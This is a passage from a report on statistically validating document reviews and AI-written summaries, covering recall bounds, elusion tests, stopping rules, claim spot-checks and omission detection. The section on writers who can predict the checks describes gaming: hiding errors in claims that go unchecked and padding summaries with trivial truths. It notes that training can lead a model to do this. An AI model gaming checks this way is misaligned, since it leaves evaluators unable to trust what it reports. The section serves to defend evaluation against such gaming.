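
The proof covers procedures that are valid whatever the labels are. Its conclusion may not hold for a procedure that assumes something about the excluded documents, but that procedure's estimate is only as good as the assumption. Yang and colleagues, for example, estimate recall by adding up the software's predicted probabilities of relevance for the unread documents. They acknowledge that this method assumes accurate probabilities, an assumption that rarely holds exactly.

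*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) has the same limit. People and language models screened 1,131 abstracts for a research review, and full-text reading confirmed that 316 of the studies were eligible. The two human procedures had kept 82% to 83% of these. Nobody read the full text of the 209 records that had not gone forward to full-text review, so the paper reports its figures as "operational" recall. If all 209 had been eligible, which is very unlikely but consistent with the labels, the human procedures' recall could have been as low as 50%.

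Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also calculate how much of the excluded pool a reviewer has to read. Suppose the pool holds N0 documents and an audit has to rule out m or more missed relevant ones. The audit should pass a pool with no relevant documents with probability at least 1 − β, and wrongly pass a pool with m or more relevant documents with probability at most δ.

Run the audit on a pool with nothing relevant in it, and let T be the number of excluded documents it covers on average. Then hide m relevant documents at random places in the pool. The chance that the audit reaches any of them is at most mT/N0. If it reaches none, it gets the same labels as before and passes the pool again, this time wrongly. So it passes wrongly with probability at least (1 − β) − mT/N0, and this must not exceed δ. Rearranging gives

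T ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N0/m

This holds even if the audit chooses each document based on earlier ones and is given the labels for all the selected documents. A plain random sample does nearly as well. Finding nothing relevant in a random sample of N0 × (1 − δ^(1/m)) documents is enough to rule out m missed ones. The table applies both formulas to a pool of 100,000 documents, with β and δ at 5%.

| Missed documents to rule out | Minimum for any audit, on average | Plain random sample, none relevant |
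|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 90 | 300 |
| 100 or more | 900 | 2,952 |
| 10 or more | 9,000 | 25,887 |
| 1 or more | 90,000 | 95,000 |

A better method of choosing which documents to read can reduce the reading by at most about 70%, unless it relies on assumptions about where the relevant ones are. Confirming that the review missed nothing requires reading nearly the whole pool.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that checking the answer against those passages cannot show whether the retrieval step missed a relevant one. To find out, someone has to sample the passages it did not return.

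### Why the certifying sample must be fresh

A team should use the relevant documents it finds in its sample to improve the software, but it can't then count the same sample as evidence about the improved version. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the team to settle both the process and the audit rule before anyone sees the labels that will certify them. Learning only "pass" or "fail" counts as seeing the labels, because a team that changes its cutoff after a failure has used the result.

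Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe a common practice that breaks this rule. The team reviews until it seems to have found most of the relevant documents, then samples the excluded pool. If the sample is clean, the team stops; otherwise it adds the sample to the training data, resumes the review and tests again later.

Repeated testing is risky because the process stops at the first clean sample, even if that sample was clean by luck. Suppose 5% of the excluded documents are relevant throughout. A single sample of 59 documents will contain no relevant ones 4.8% of the time, but at least one of five such samples will be clean 22% of the time. Drawing new documents for each test is necessary but does not remove this risk. The team should also divide the chance of error it will accept among the tests it plans. If it accepts 5% in total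 and plans five tests, each test gets 1%, and each sample must grow from 59 documents to 90.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a method that needs fewer documents when a team is choosing among several cutoffs it fixed in advance. The team tests the cutoffs from loosest to strictest, stops at the first failure, and uses the last cutoff that passed. Because a stricter cutoff can only miss more, the team ends up with an unacceptable one only if the loosest of the unacceptable cutoffs passes its test, which is a single 5% risk however many cutoffs there are. A team that wants valid limits for ten cutoffs at once needs 104 clean documents for each instead of 59.

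### How a low elusion rate hides poor recall

Grossman and Cormack conclude, "By itself, elusion conveys no useful information." In their example, 1% of a collection is relevant and a review finds none of it, yet its elusion rate is only 1%.

The number of relevant documents a search missed is meaningful only in comparison with the number it found. Both can be estimated by sampling the selected and the excluded documents. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, software selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and excludes 70,000. A reader finds nothing relevant in a sample of 300 excluded sentences, so the software missed at most 853 relevant ones. In a sample of 500 selected sentences, 100 are relevant, so the selected pool holds at least 4,983 relevant ones. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85.3%. Each of the two limits has a 2.5% risk of being wrong, so the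 result has 95% confidence. Even one relevant sentence among the 300 would have lowered the minimum recall to 79%, and two would have lowered it to 75%.

Lawsuits often have a third stage at which documents can be lost, because people read what the software selects and sometimes mislabel it. Douglas Forrest gives an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*.

| | Readers marked relevant | Readers marked not relevant | Nobody read |
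|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test, which samples only the unread documents, gives an estimated recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers had already read most of the missing documents, so they were outside the elusion test's sample.

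Forrest's example assumes very careless readers, but the problem occurs in real reviews. He lists five instances from a 2024 comparison that Grossman and Cormack helped to write. Estimates from elusion alone were 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the fuller estimates, and in one instance the two were 91% and 55%. In 2018 a federal court adopted the three samples in an antitrust case about broiler chickens, through an order that Grossman wrote as special master. Courts handling claims against Uber and claims over insulin prices have since required the same approach and rejected proposals to test only the excluded pool. Forrest has advised plaintiffs in both of those cases, so he is not neutral, but the arithmetic is correct regardless of his involvement.

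Losses also compound across stages. If a keyword search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, the software selects 70% of those, and the readers recognise 70% of the relevant ones they see, the whole review has a recall of 34%. An elusion test of the software's rejects detects only the second of these losses. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend sampling everything that the review left out for any reason. They also recommend shuffling the samples together so that the person labelling them cannot tell which documents the review rejected, since knowing this tends to influence the label.

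### When to stop a continuous review

Many reviews have no fixed cutoff. The software shows readers the documents it ranks highest, uses their decisions to rerank the rest, and repeats this until someone stops the review. The excluded pool is whatever remains unread, so recall depends on when the review stops.

The stopping rules that take the least work need no extra sample and use only the documents already reviewed. The *knee method*, which Yang and colleagues describe, stops the review when relevant documents are turning up at about a sixth of the earlier rate or less, with a stricter threshold if the review has found fewer than 150 relevant documents. But its inventors designed it for a recall of about 70%, and it doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

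Lewis and colleagues wanted a reliable rule for when to stop a review. Before the review starts, an expert labels a random sample of the collection, and the team sets aside a list of the relevant documents in it. As the readers work, the team counts how many of the listed documents they have found. If the team stops as soon as the readers have found 80% of the list, true recall will be below 80% on average, because the team checks repeatedly and stops the first time the estimate is high enough. In a simple case with a target of 50% and ten listed documents, their formula gives an average true recall of about 45%. Even a rule that was right on average would miss its target about half the time.

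Their solution is to fix in advance the number j of listed documents that the readers must reach. For a recall target t, it is the smallest j for which

P(Bin(r, t) ≤ j − 1) ≥ 1 − α

If recall were still below t, the probability that the readers had reached j of the r documents would be at most α. The team sets j before the review begins, so frequent checking does no harm. These are the values for 80% recall with 95% confidence.

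| Relevant documents in the sample (r) | Number the readers must reach (j) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

With a list of 14, the readers have to find every document on it, including any that the expert labelled relevant by mistake, so they may go on reading long after recall has passed 80%. A larger sample takes more reading at the start but usually lets them stop sooner. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews on nine topics, drawing 100 samples of each size. On one topic, the worst case with 14 relevant documents required 14 times as much reading as the worst case with 30. The exception was a topic so rare that finding each relevant document for the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones. On that topic, the smallest sample required the least reading overall.

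Researchers have since fitted statistical models to the rate at which relevant documents appear, and have trained stopping policies by reinforcement learning, as in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025). *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticizes all these methods for aiming at a recall target, and proposes stopping based on the value of further reading to the decision the review informs. This suits a medical review, whose conclusion may be settled before anyone has found the last trial. It suits a lawsuit less well, because the side reading the documents shouldn't decide that the remaining evidence would change nothing.

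### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison by Keeling and colleagues of two ways to review 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In one, a generative AI tool called aiR labelled every document. In the other, an older machine-learning tool called RAL chose documents for contract lawyers to read and label. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The aiR review had found 64 of them, and the RAL review had found 47.

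| | Recall (95% interval) | Share of flagged documents that were relevant (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) |
| RAL with contract lawyers | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |

Redgrave made its data available, and Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, used them to show that the recall comparison between the AI tool and the older process was uneven. The older process got credit for a document only if the software selected it and a contract lawyer then marked it relevant, while the AI tool got credit for everything it flagged. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and these rejections account for nearly all the relevant documents that the older process missed.

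Cormack and Grossman then scored both tools the same way. When the lawyers had the final say on both, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the AI. When every document a tool selected counted, recall was 97.2% for the older tool and 88% for the AI.

The second comparison is also uneven, because the older tool had sent the lawyers 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, while the AI's figures imply that it flagged only about 22%. Even a random selection as large as the older tool's would have contained about 76% of the relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman accept that handing over everything the older tool selected would probably cost too much. Their better evidence is a third method, which learned from the lawyers' labels on 2,000 documents and then ranked the whole collection. At the AI's cutoffs, this method's recall was within the sampling error of the AI's. Cormack and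 Grossman invented the method and own the trademark on the approach it grew out of, so a test by someone else would be useful. The study also covers only one case, one team and one set of prompts.

The older tool's own elusion test had shown 100% recall. According to the working paper, which ACEDS quotes, the test found nothing relevant in the excluded pool. That was a fair result for the software, which had selected 71 of the 73 documents, but the test could not detect the ones that the lawyers rejected.

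### When reviewers disagree about relevance

"Rejected" may be too harsh, because it assumes that the expert was right. Cormack and Grossman measured agreement by *overlap*, the number of documents that both parties call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. For the expert and the contract lawyers it was 0.322, or about 48 documents out of 149 in the sample.

Such disagreement is normal. Cormack and Grossman list earlier comparisons in which the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. Even when one expert judged the same documents at different times, the overlap was between 0.602 and 0.806. Language models are not perfectly consistent either. Figalová and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same instructions, and the runs disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records. Of the studies that proved eligible, 29 were kept by only one run.

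Recall therefore measures agreement with a particular reader. Grossman and Cormack think a single qualified reviewer is unlikely to exceed about 70% recall when another one judges the result. A much higher figure can mean that the review was excellent, or that the person who checked it shared its assumptions. In the extreme case, a review checked against its own labels has a recall of 100%.

Larger samples do not correct a reader's errors, because they only narrow the range around that one reader's opinion. As in a spot-check, the evaluator can allow for relevant documents that the reader overlooks by dividing the limit on the elusion rate by the reader's sensitivity. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that this correction does not work for the recall guarantee based on both pools, because a reader who marks irrelevant documents as relevant inflates the number of relevant documents found.

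Grossman and Cormack suggest having two equally qualified teams independently label the same sample. One team's labels serve as the standard, and the other team's recall against them shows what a careful human reviewer would score. If the review's recall matches the second team's, its shortfall from 100% is probably a difference of opinion. When they proposed this in 2020, nobody had yet used it to validate a review. They also advise reading the missed documents instead of only counting them, since a review can find 80% of the relevant documents and still miss the one kind that would decide the case.

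## Spot-checking a summary of many sources

An evaluator with a summary of fifty accident reports usually has the reports but not the time to compare every statement with all of them. A spot-check will estimate the share of wrong claims, but the evaluator often has to decide whether to rely on the whole summary. For that decision, a few checks that find no errors are weaker evidence than they seem.

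### The procedure

1. Once the text is final, split it into separate claims and number them. Include the overall conclusion and any statement that one thing caused or outweighed another.
2. Fix the number of claims to check and the result that will count as a pass, then let a random number generator choose the claims.
3. Check each chosen claim against all the sources it rests on, including relevant ones that the summary doesn't cite.
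4. Accept the summary, check more of it, check all of it, or send it back.

Software can do most of the splitting. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, a human audit of 500 automatically extracted claims found that 96% had correct boundaries. But splitting can lose part of a claim's meaning. "Training budgets fell, so accidents rose" becomes two statements that may both be true even if the lower budgets didn't cause the rise in accidents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting preserves truth. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by checking whole sentences and counting a sentence as wrong if any part of it was.

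The third step takes the most time. If the summary states that 31 of the 50 reports blame poor training and cites two of them, reading those two does not confirm the count. Some claims have no citation to start from. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI research systems, found explicit citations on only 62.5% of the checkable claims in the reports it evaluated, so the evaluator must first work out where the others came from. Even a claim that every cited document supports can mislead by leaving something out, as *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) points out.

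If the sample contains an error, correcting that claim is not enough, because one wrong claim in a random sample of ten suggests about four in a summary of forty claims.

### The chance that a flawed summary passes

Suppose the summary makes n claims, f of them are wrong, and the evaluator checks b and passes the summary only if all b are correct. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b claims from n, all equally likely, and C(n − f, b) of them avoid every wrong claim. The chance that the flawed summary passes is therefore

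q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

If 2 of 40 claims are wrong and 5 are checked at random, the chance of missing both errors is 501,942 / 658,008, or about 76%. The errors' positions in the summary don't affect this chance, because the draw is random.

An evaluator with 60% sensitivity, which is within the range estimated for Huang and colleagues' specialists, would pass the same summary about 85% of the time.

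### What a pass is worth

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use this formula to calculate what they call the *predictive value of pass*. It is the probability that a summary contains no wrong claims, given that it has passed the check. Let p be the probability, before any checking, that the summary contains no wrong claims. A sound summary always passes and a flawed one passes with probability q, so

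predictive value of pass = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If p is 50%, checking five of 40 claims and finding no errors raises it only to 57%. The table applies the formula with p also at 50%, assuming that a flawed summary contains exactly two wrong claims.

| Claims in the summary | Chance a flawed summary passes 5 checks | Chance a summary that passed is sound | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
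|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

The longer summaries contain no more errors than the short one, only more true claims, so each check is less likely to find an error. A flawed summary therefore passes more often, and passing is weaker evidence that a summary is accurate. Bańka and Chudziak call this evidentiary dilution. When errors are few, the chance q that a flawed summary passes is roughly e^(−bf/n), so the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the length of the summary to keep q the same.

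They tested the formula on artificial summaries assembled from FEVEROUS, a set of claims already labelled as supported by evidence or not. For each summary size, they built 1,000 summaries with no wrong claims and 1,000 with a fixed number of wrong claims, then ran 20 random checks on each summary. As summaries with two wrong claims grew from 10 claims to 80, their pass rate rose from 22% to 88%, and the share of passing summaries that were sound fell from 82% to 53%. The pass rate for sound and flawed summaries together rose from 61% to 94%, so someone who watched only that rate would think quality was improving.

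Dilution is much weaker when the number of errors grows with the length of the summary. When a fifth of the claims in flawed summaries were wrong at every length, the predictive value of a pass fell only from 0.82 to 0.76 as summaries got longer. Five checks are likely to expose a careless summary but likely to miss two serious mistakes in an otherwise careful one.

The confidence an evaluator needs before accepting a summary depends on the stakes. If accepting a sound summary does good V and accepting a flawed one does harm L, the evaluator should accept after a pass only when the pass's predictive value is at least L / (V + L). If the harm is four times the good, the threshold is 80%, so five clean checks would justify accepting the summary with 10 claims but not the one with 20.

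The experiment tested little beyond the arithmetic. Bańka and Chudziak knew the correct label of every claim, so their checks never went wrong, and they used no summaries written by a person or a model. They also note that real claims differ in importance and that real errors may be related. An evaluator doesn't know f or p in advance and has to try several plausible values.

The investment memos suggest some realistic figures. Four AI systems wrote 1,440 memos, averaging between 48 and 63 claims depending on the system. Company filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, yet 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. For three of the systems, these flawed memos had about 1.5 contradicted claims on average. Suppose, then, that a memo has 50 claims, a 60% chance of having none wrong, and exactly one wrong claim if it is flawed. Checking five claims and finding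 no errors raises the chance that the whole memo is correct from 60% to 62.5%. Reaching 90% takes 42 checks, so the evaluator might as well check all 50.

The fourth system, Codex, shows why f is hard to guess from an error rate. If its errors had been spread evenly, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, because the errors were clustered, averaging three per flawed memo.

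### Checking important or suspicious claims more often

Uniform sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, even though some claims matter more than others. An evaluator who draws 5 claims from 40 has only a one-in-eight chance of checking the main conclusion.

Scores that count all claims equally have the same weakness. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had a language model answer 6,733 questions and then falsify the most important fact in each answer. One altered answer called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. They scored the answers with FActScore, which splits a text into claims and reports the share a source supports. On open-ended questions, the average score fell only from 83.6% to 78.8%, and deleting the fact instead of falsifying it left the score at 83.6%. On questions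 with a single answer, FActScore fell by 6 points, but a score based only on the claims a model labelled vital fell by 24. The labels work less well for open-ended questions, where it is often unclear which claim matters most.

Huang and colleagues sampled claims according to their importance. They rated each claim in a report from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (removing it would break the central argument). In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. Within each level, they were more likely to draw claims that an automatic checker had marked as unsupported.

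Excluding planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. This is not the error rate of AI-written reports, because the claims were chosen for being likely to contain errors.

A cardiology study measured how much more often suspicious claims are wrong. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had one language model answer medical questions and another check each claim in the answers against European guidelines. The model that had written the answers, which was stronger than the checker, then reviewed 300 of the claims that the checker had accepted, and disputed 11. A doctor judged all 11 disputed claims and 89 drawn at random from the other 289, without seeing the models' verdicts. The doctor found errors in 3 of the disputed claims (27.3%) and 2 of the undisputed ones (2.2%).

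Five errors in 100 claims looks like an error rate of 5%. But disputed claims made up 11% of the doctor's sample and less than 4% of the 300, so each group has to count according to its true size:

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%

With so few errors the range is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7% at 95% confidence.

Checking only suspicious claims can miss most of the errors. Based on the same numbers, an estimated 3 of the 11 disputed claims and 6 or 7 of the other 289 were wrong, so roughly two-thirds of the errors were in claims that both models had accepted. That estimate rests on two errors, but an evaluator who checked only the disputed claims could not have estimated the errors in the others.

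An automatic checker's rejections can also be wrong. Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 first-pass rejections by the checker and found that only 284 (47%) were real errors. An evaluator who uses an automatic checker should confirm a rejection before failing the summary.

The weighting works for any sampling scheme in which each claim has a known chance of selection. Each wrong claim in the sample counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a summary makes 200 claims, and the evaluator checks the 20 most important and a random 30 of the other 180. They find 4 errors in the first group and 1 in the second. The first 4 count once each because every claim in that group was checked. The error in the second group counts as 6 because it had a one-in-six chance of selection. The estimate is 10 wrong claims out of 200, or 5%, while the raw count of 5 errors in 50 checked claims would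 give 10%.

Weighting cannot make up for claims that had no chance of selection, such as those at level 1 in Huang and colleagues' example. The same is true of an excluded pool that nobody reads.

Very unequal chances of selection also make the estimate unstable. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examined software that removes names, race and similar details from documents so that prosecutors can make charging decisions without them. A human reviewer read 78 of 2,081 short documents and 25 of 2,798 long ones. A mistake in a long document therefore counts more than four times as much as one in a short document, so a single long document can shift the estimate noticeably.

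That audit also combined the human labels with a language model's assessments of all 4,879 documents. In its simplest form, this method starts with the error rate implied by the model's assessments of the whole collection, then adds the weighted average of the human label minus the model's label on the sampled documents. The model makes the estimate more precise if it is usually right, and the human labels correct the estimate if it isn't.

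For a single summary, a sensible compromise is to check every central claim and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 5 of 40 claims are central and the evaluator has time to check 10. The evaluator could check all 5 central claims and a random 5 of the others, whereas a uniform random sample of 10 would miss any given central claim 75% of the time. The drawback is that if two of the other claims are wrong, the evaluator misses both 73% of the time instead of 56%.

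### Misleading summaries made of true claims

A summary can mislead even when every claim in it passes a check. *SoK* explains that readers can infer more from a text than its stated facts support.

A summary can mislead without a false claim, most simply through selection. Suppose 31 of the fifty accident reports blame poor training and 12 blame only other causes. A summary that accurately describes ten of the 12 and two of the 31 will make it seem that poor training is rarely blamed. Emphasis can also mislead, even when nothing is left out. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) had four language models summarise interviews and product reviews. Three of them changed the framing, for example from neutral to positive, in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, and the fourth did so in 34.5%. These were small or old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

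The order of true statements can suggest a false cause. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, shuffled them, and had a language model write them as a smooth story in the new order. In one example, a man was violent, and then his partner left him and went out with someone else. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

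Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scored the faithful summary above the shuffled one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore scored 50.5%. Models that judged the whole text at once did better, but the best reached only 64%. These were older models, and newer ones may do better when they read the whole text. A checker that takes one claim at a time can't detect the order, however good the model is. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which checks both the claims and the order of events, beat the other claim-based methods by more than 8%.

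The most important distortion in research summaries is a conclusion stronger than the evidence behind it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared scientific abstracts with 4,300 summaries of papers by language models and found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries. For example, "the drug helped patients in this trial" becomes "the drug helps patients", and a hurried evaluator may mark the second as supported by the first. *ReportLogic* (2026) found AI-written reports that listed government policies and then concluded that market demand would grow, without intermediate steps that a reader could check.

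The list of claims should therefore include the conclusion and the causal links, and the evaluator should always check them. The evaluator can ask someone who has seen only the summary to write down what they take from it, then check those statements against all the sources. For the accident reports, the statement "training was a minor cause" would immediately fail this check.

A model can also read whole reports, but that doesn't replace checking them. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, had a model compare pairs of research reports on the same question and look up only the claims that could change its verdict. It agreed with people's overall preference in 69 of 80 pairs, and leaving the look-up results out of the scoring did not change that number. A model that only read both reports agreed in 67. Agreement was lowest, at 59%, on which report had the better evidence. The method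 also recognised 32 of 40 deliberate improvements to reports but only 19 of 40 deliberate changes for the worse, which matter most to an evaluator.

### When the writer can predict the checks

The pass probabilities above assume that the writer doesn't know which claims the evaluator will check. A writer who does know can put the errors elsewhere. The flawed summary then always passes (q = 1), and a pass leaves the evaluator as confident as before.

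A writer who knows only part of how evaluators choose claims to check can still take advantage of it. If they check only claims with citations, the writer can leave the citation off a doubtful one. If they check all 5 central claims but only 5 of the other 35, an error is less likely to be caught among the 35. If they check no claims rated unimportant, the writer can phrase an important one as background so that it gets a low rating. This can happen without dishonesty, because training that rewards a model for passing checks favours whatever passes, including errors in claims that nobody checks.

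A checker can keep the writer from hiding errors outside the sample by drawing it after the final text is handed over, using random numbers that the writer can't see or influence. If every claim has the same chance of selection, even a writer who knows the method can't make errors less likely to be checked by moving them. Schemes that favour important claims give up some of this protection, which is another reason to keep a random sample of everything else.

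The writer can still control the number of claims. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is human and earns a perfect score for accuracy. Padding can also hide errors from a spot-check. If a summary has 40 claims, two of them wrong, adding 40 trivial truths raises its chance of passing five checks from 76% to 88%. The evaluator can remove repeated and trivial claims before drawing the sample. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either increasing the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting the length of the text. Whether a writer would still take the risk depends on what happens after a failed check.

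## Finding what a summary left out

An *omission* is something in the sources that the summary should have reported but did not. Checking the summary's claims cannot reveal one. Suppose the same faulty valve failed in nine of the fifty accidents and the summary never mentions it. An evaluator could check all 40 of the summary's claims and find nothing wrong, because none of them is about the valve.

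To find the missing valve, the evaluator has to start from the accident reports. This takes more reading than a spot-check, but omissions are too common to ignore. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors.

### Turning one question about absence into many about presence

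1. Write down who will use the summary and what makes a fact important enough to include.
2. Draw a random sample of passages from all the sources, including those that the summary doesn't cite.
3. Ask someone who has not seen the summary to list the facts in these passages and mark the ones that pass the threshold.
4. Look for each marked fact in the summary. Answer "present" only with a quotation from the summary, and "absent" only after reading all of it.
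5. Report the share of marked facts that are missing, and name each missing fact.

To check whether a summary left anything out, an evaluator has to consider everything in fifty reports. Checking whether it mentions the valve is much easier. One line can show that it does, and if it doesn't, the evaluator can confirm that by reading the whole summary, which is short.

The threshold comes first because an evaluator who already knows which facts are missing can easily decide that they were unimportant, or that they were important if the evaluator wants to reject the summary. As with a spot-check, the writer shouldn't see the list before handing over the final text. The evaluator should also limit the summary's length, since the writer could otherwise avoid omissions by copying out every report. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) measures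 completeness as the share of key facts that a summary contains, and scores conciseness separately.

### An example with sixty passages

Suppose the fifty reports contain 3,000 passages and the evaluator draws 60 at random. A safety engineer lists the facts in those 60 passages and marks 12 that would affect which repairs a plant manager pays for. The summary includes 9 of the 12, so the estimated omission rate is 3/12, or 25%. The method used for elusion rates gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 57%.

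The range is wide because the sample size is the 12 important facts, not the 60 passages. Narrowing the range to about ten points on either side would take about 72 important facts, and the engineer would probably have to read 360 passages to find them. Even if the summary had contained all 12 facts, the zero-miss bound on the omission rate would have been 22%.

Someone who needs a summary with almost no important omissions can still reject this one, because even the bottom of the range is above 5%. But the range assumes that the 12 facts are independent. If all three missing facts came from one report that the writer skipped, the true uncertainty is larger.

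Sampling passages also favours facts that the sources repeat. A finding that appears in only one of the 3,000 passages has a 2% chance of entering the sample, even if it is the most important one. The evaluator can reduce the risk of missing such a finding by reading the conclusions of every report and sampling only from the remaining passages.

### How often AI judges notice an omission

An AI judge is a language model that checks a text against its sources and reports problems. To test such judges, Fox and colleagues needed medical notes known to be missing a particular fact. They first considered notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations, but all 98 of the notes they audited differed from the transcript in at least one material way. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other model calls audit the lists, and repaired the notes to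 match. Then they deleted one fact from a copy of a repaired note.

Removing every trace of a fact from a note was difficult, and 44% of the attempts failed, because the notes stated 32% of the facts in more than one place. The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 complete notes. Of the notes with an omission, 150 kept no trace of the fact, 86 kept a fragment, and 57 still stated it elsewhere.

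Eight versions of an ordinary judge read each note as a whole. They differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. The judges ranked a note with an added or altered fact below its correct copy 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. They ranked a note with a missing fact below its complete copy only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

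In practice there is no complete copy to compare with, so the judge sees one note and has to decide whether to flag it. The best-scoring version flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and having a program optimise the prompt mostly made the judges flag more notes of both kinds or fewer of both.

Asking about each fact separately worked better. In Fox and colleagues' system, one model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another call removes weak facts and grades the others as critical, supporting or peripheral. The judge marks each fact as present, partly present or absent, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. An alternative that uses fewer model calls is to have the model list the transcript's facts and look for each one in the note in a single prompt, with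 enough room to reason.

| Method | Ranks a note with an added or altered fact below its correct copy | Ranks a note with a missing fact below its complete copy | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, asked eight times | 94% | 63% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Overall yes/no verdict, asked eight times | 87% | 59% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 66% | 80% | 24.6% | 2.7% |
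| One prompt that lists the facts and looks for each | 98% | 67% | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better methods miss most omissions, so a flag is much stronger evidence than a pass. If half of all notes have an omission, a flag from the separate verdicts raises the probability that a note has one to 90%, but a pass lowers it only to 44%. Unlike the single prompt, the separate verdicts also identify the missing fact, but they cost about ten times as much per note. They are poor at detecting invented facts, so the evaluator still has to spot-check the claims.

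Averaging the verdicts makes them much less useful for detecting omissions. On a subset of 131 omissions, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%. Averaging the same verdicts into one score caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score recovered only about a third of the improvement.

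### Omissions that still escaped

Both methods failed on the 57 notes that still stated the missing fact somewhere else. The separate verdicts caught none of them, and the single prompt caught 4, about the rate at which it flagged complete notes.

It is debatable whether these are omissions, since the information is still there. But across the benchmark, the remaining mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 such cases, and a doctor who looks for an allergy under "Allergies" may not see it in the treatment plan. Similarly, a summary of accident reports may mention the valve in its background section but leave it out of its conclusions. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, though they did not test this. For a summary, an evaluator can ask whether the conclusions mention the valve.

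The thresholds did not carry over from the test notes to real ones. On 261 notes from a companion census of commercial AI scribes, the separate verdicts flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags on the other notes may reflect real omissions that the census missed. Anyone who uses such a judge should set its threshold on texts like the ones it will check.

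Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the system with separate verdicts. The system also resembles the way they built the test, since both start by listing the transcript's facts. A simpler per-fact method with its own prompts ranked the notes about as well, so the resemblance is less likely to explain the result. Most of the experiments used one family of models, and the ordinary judges weren't allowed to reason. Reasoning raised one judge's ranking score on the subset from 57% to 67%, but the gap between omissions and other errors remained.

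People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The doctors caught other planted errors at roughly the same rate, so unlike the models, they weren't notably worse at finding omissions.

### AbsenceBench and newer models

Language models can miss a gap even when they have the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on poems, sequences of numbers and code changes. Each model received the original and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The score, F1, combines the share of missing items that a model found with the share of its listed items that were missing.

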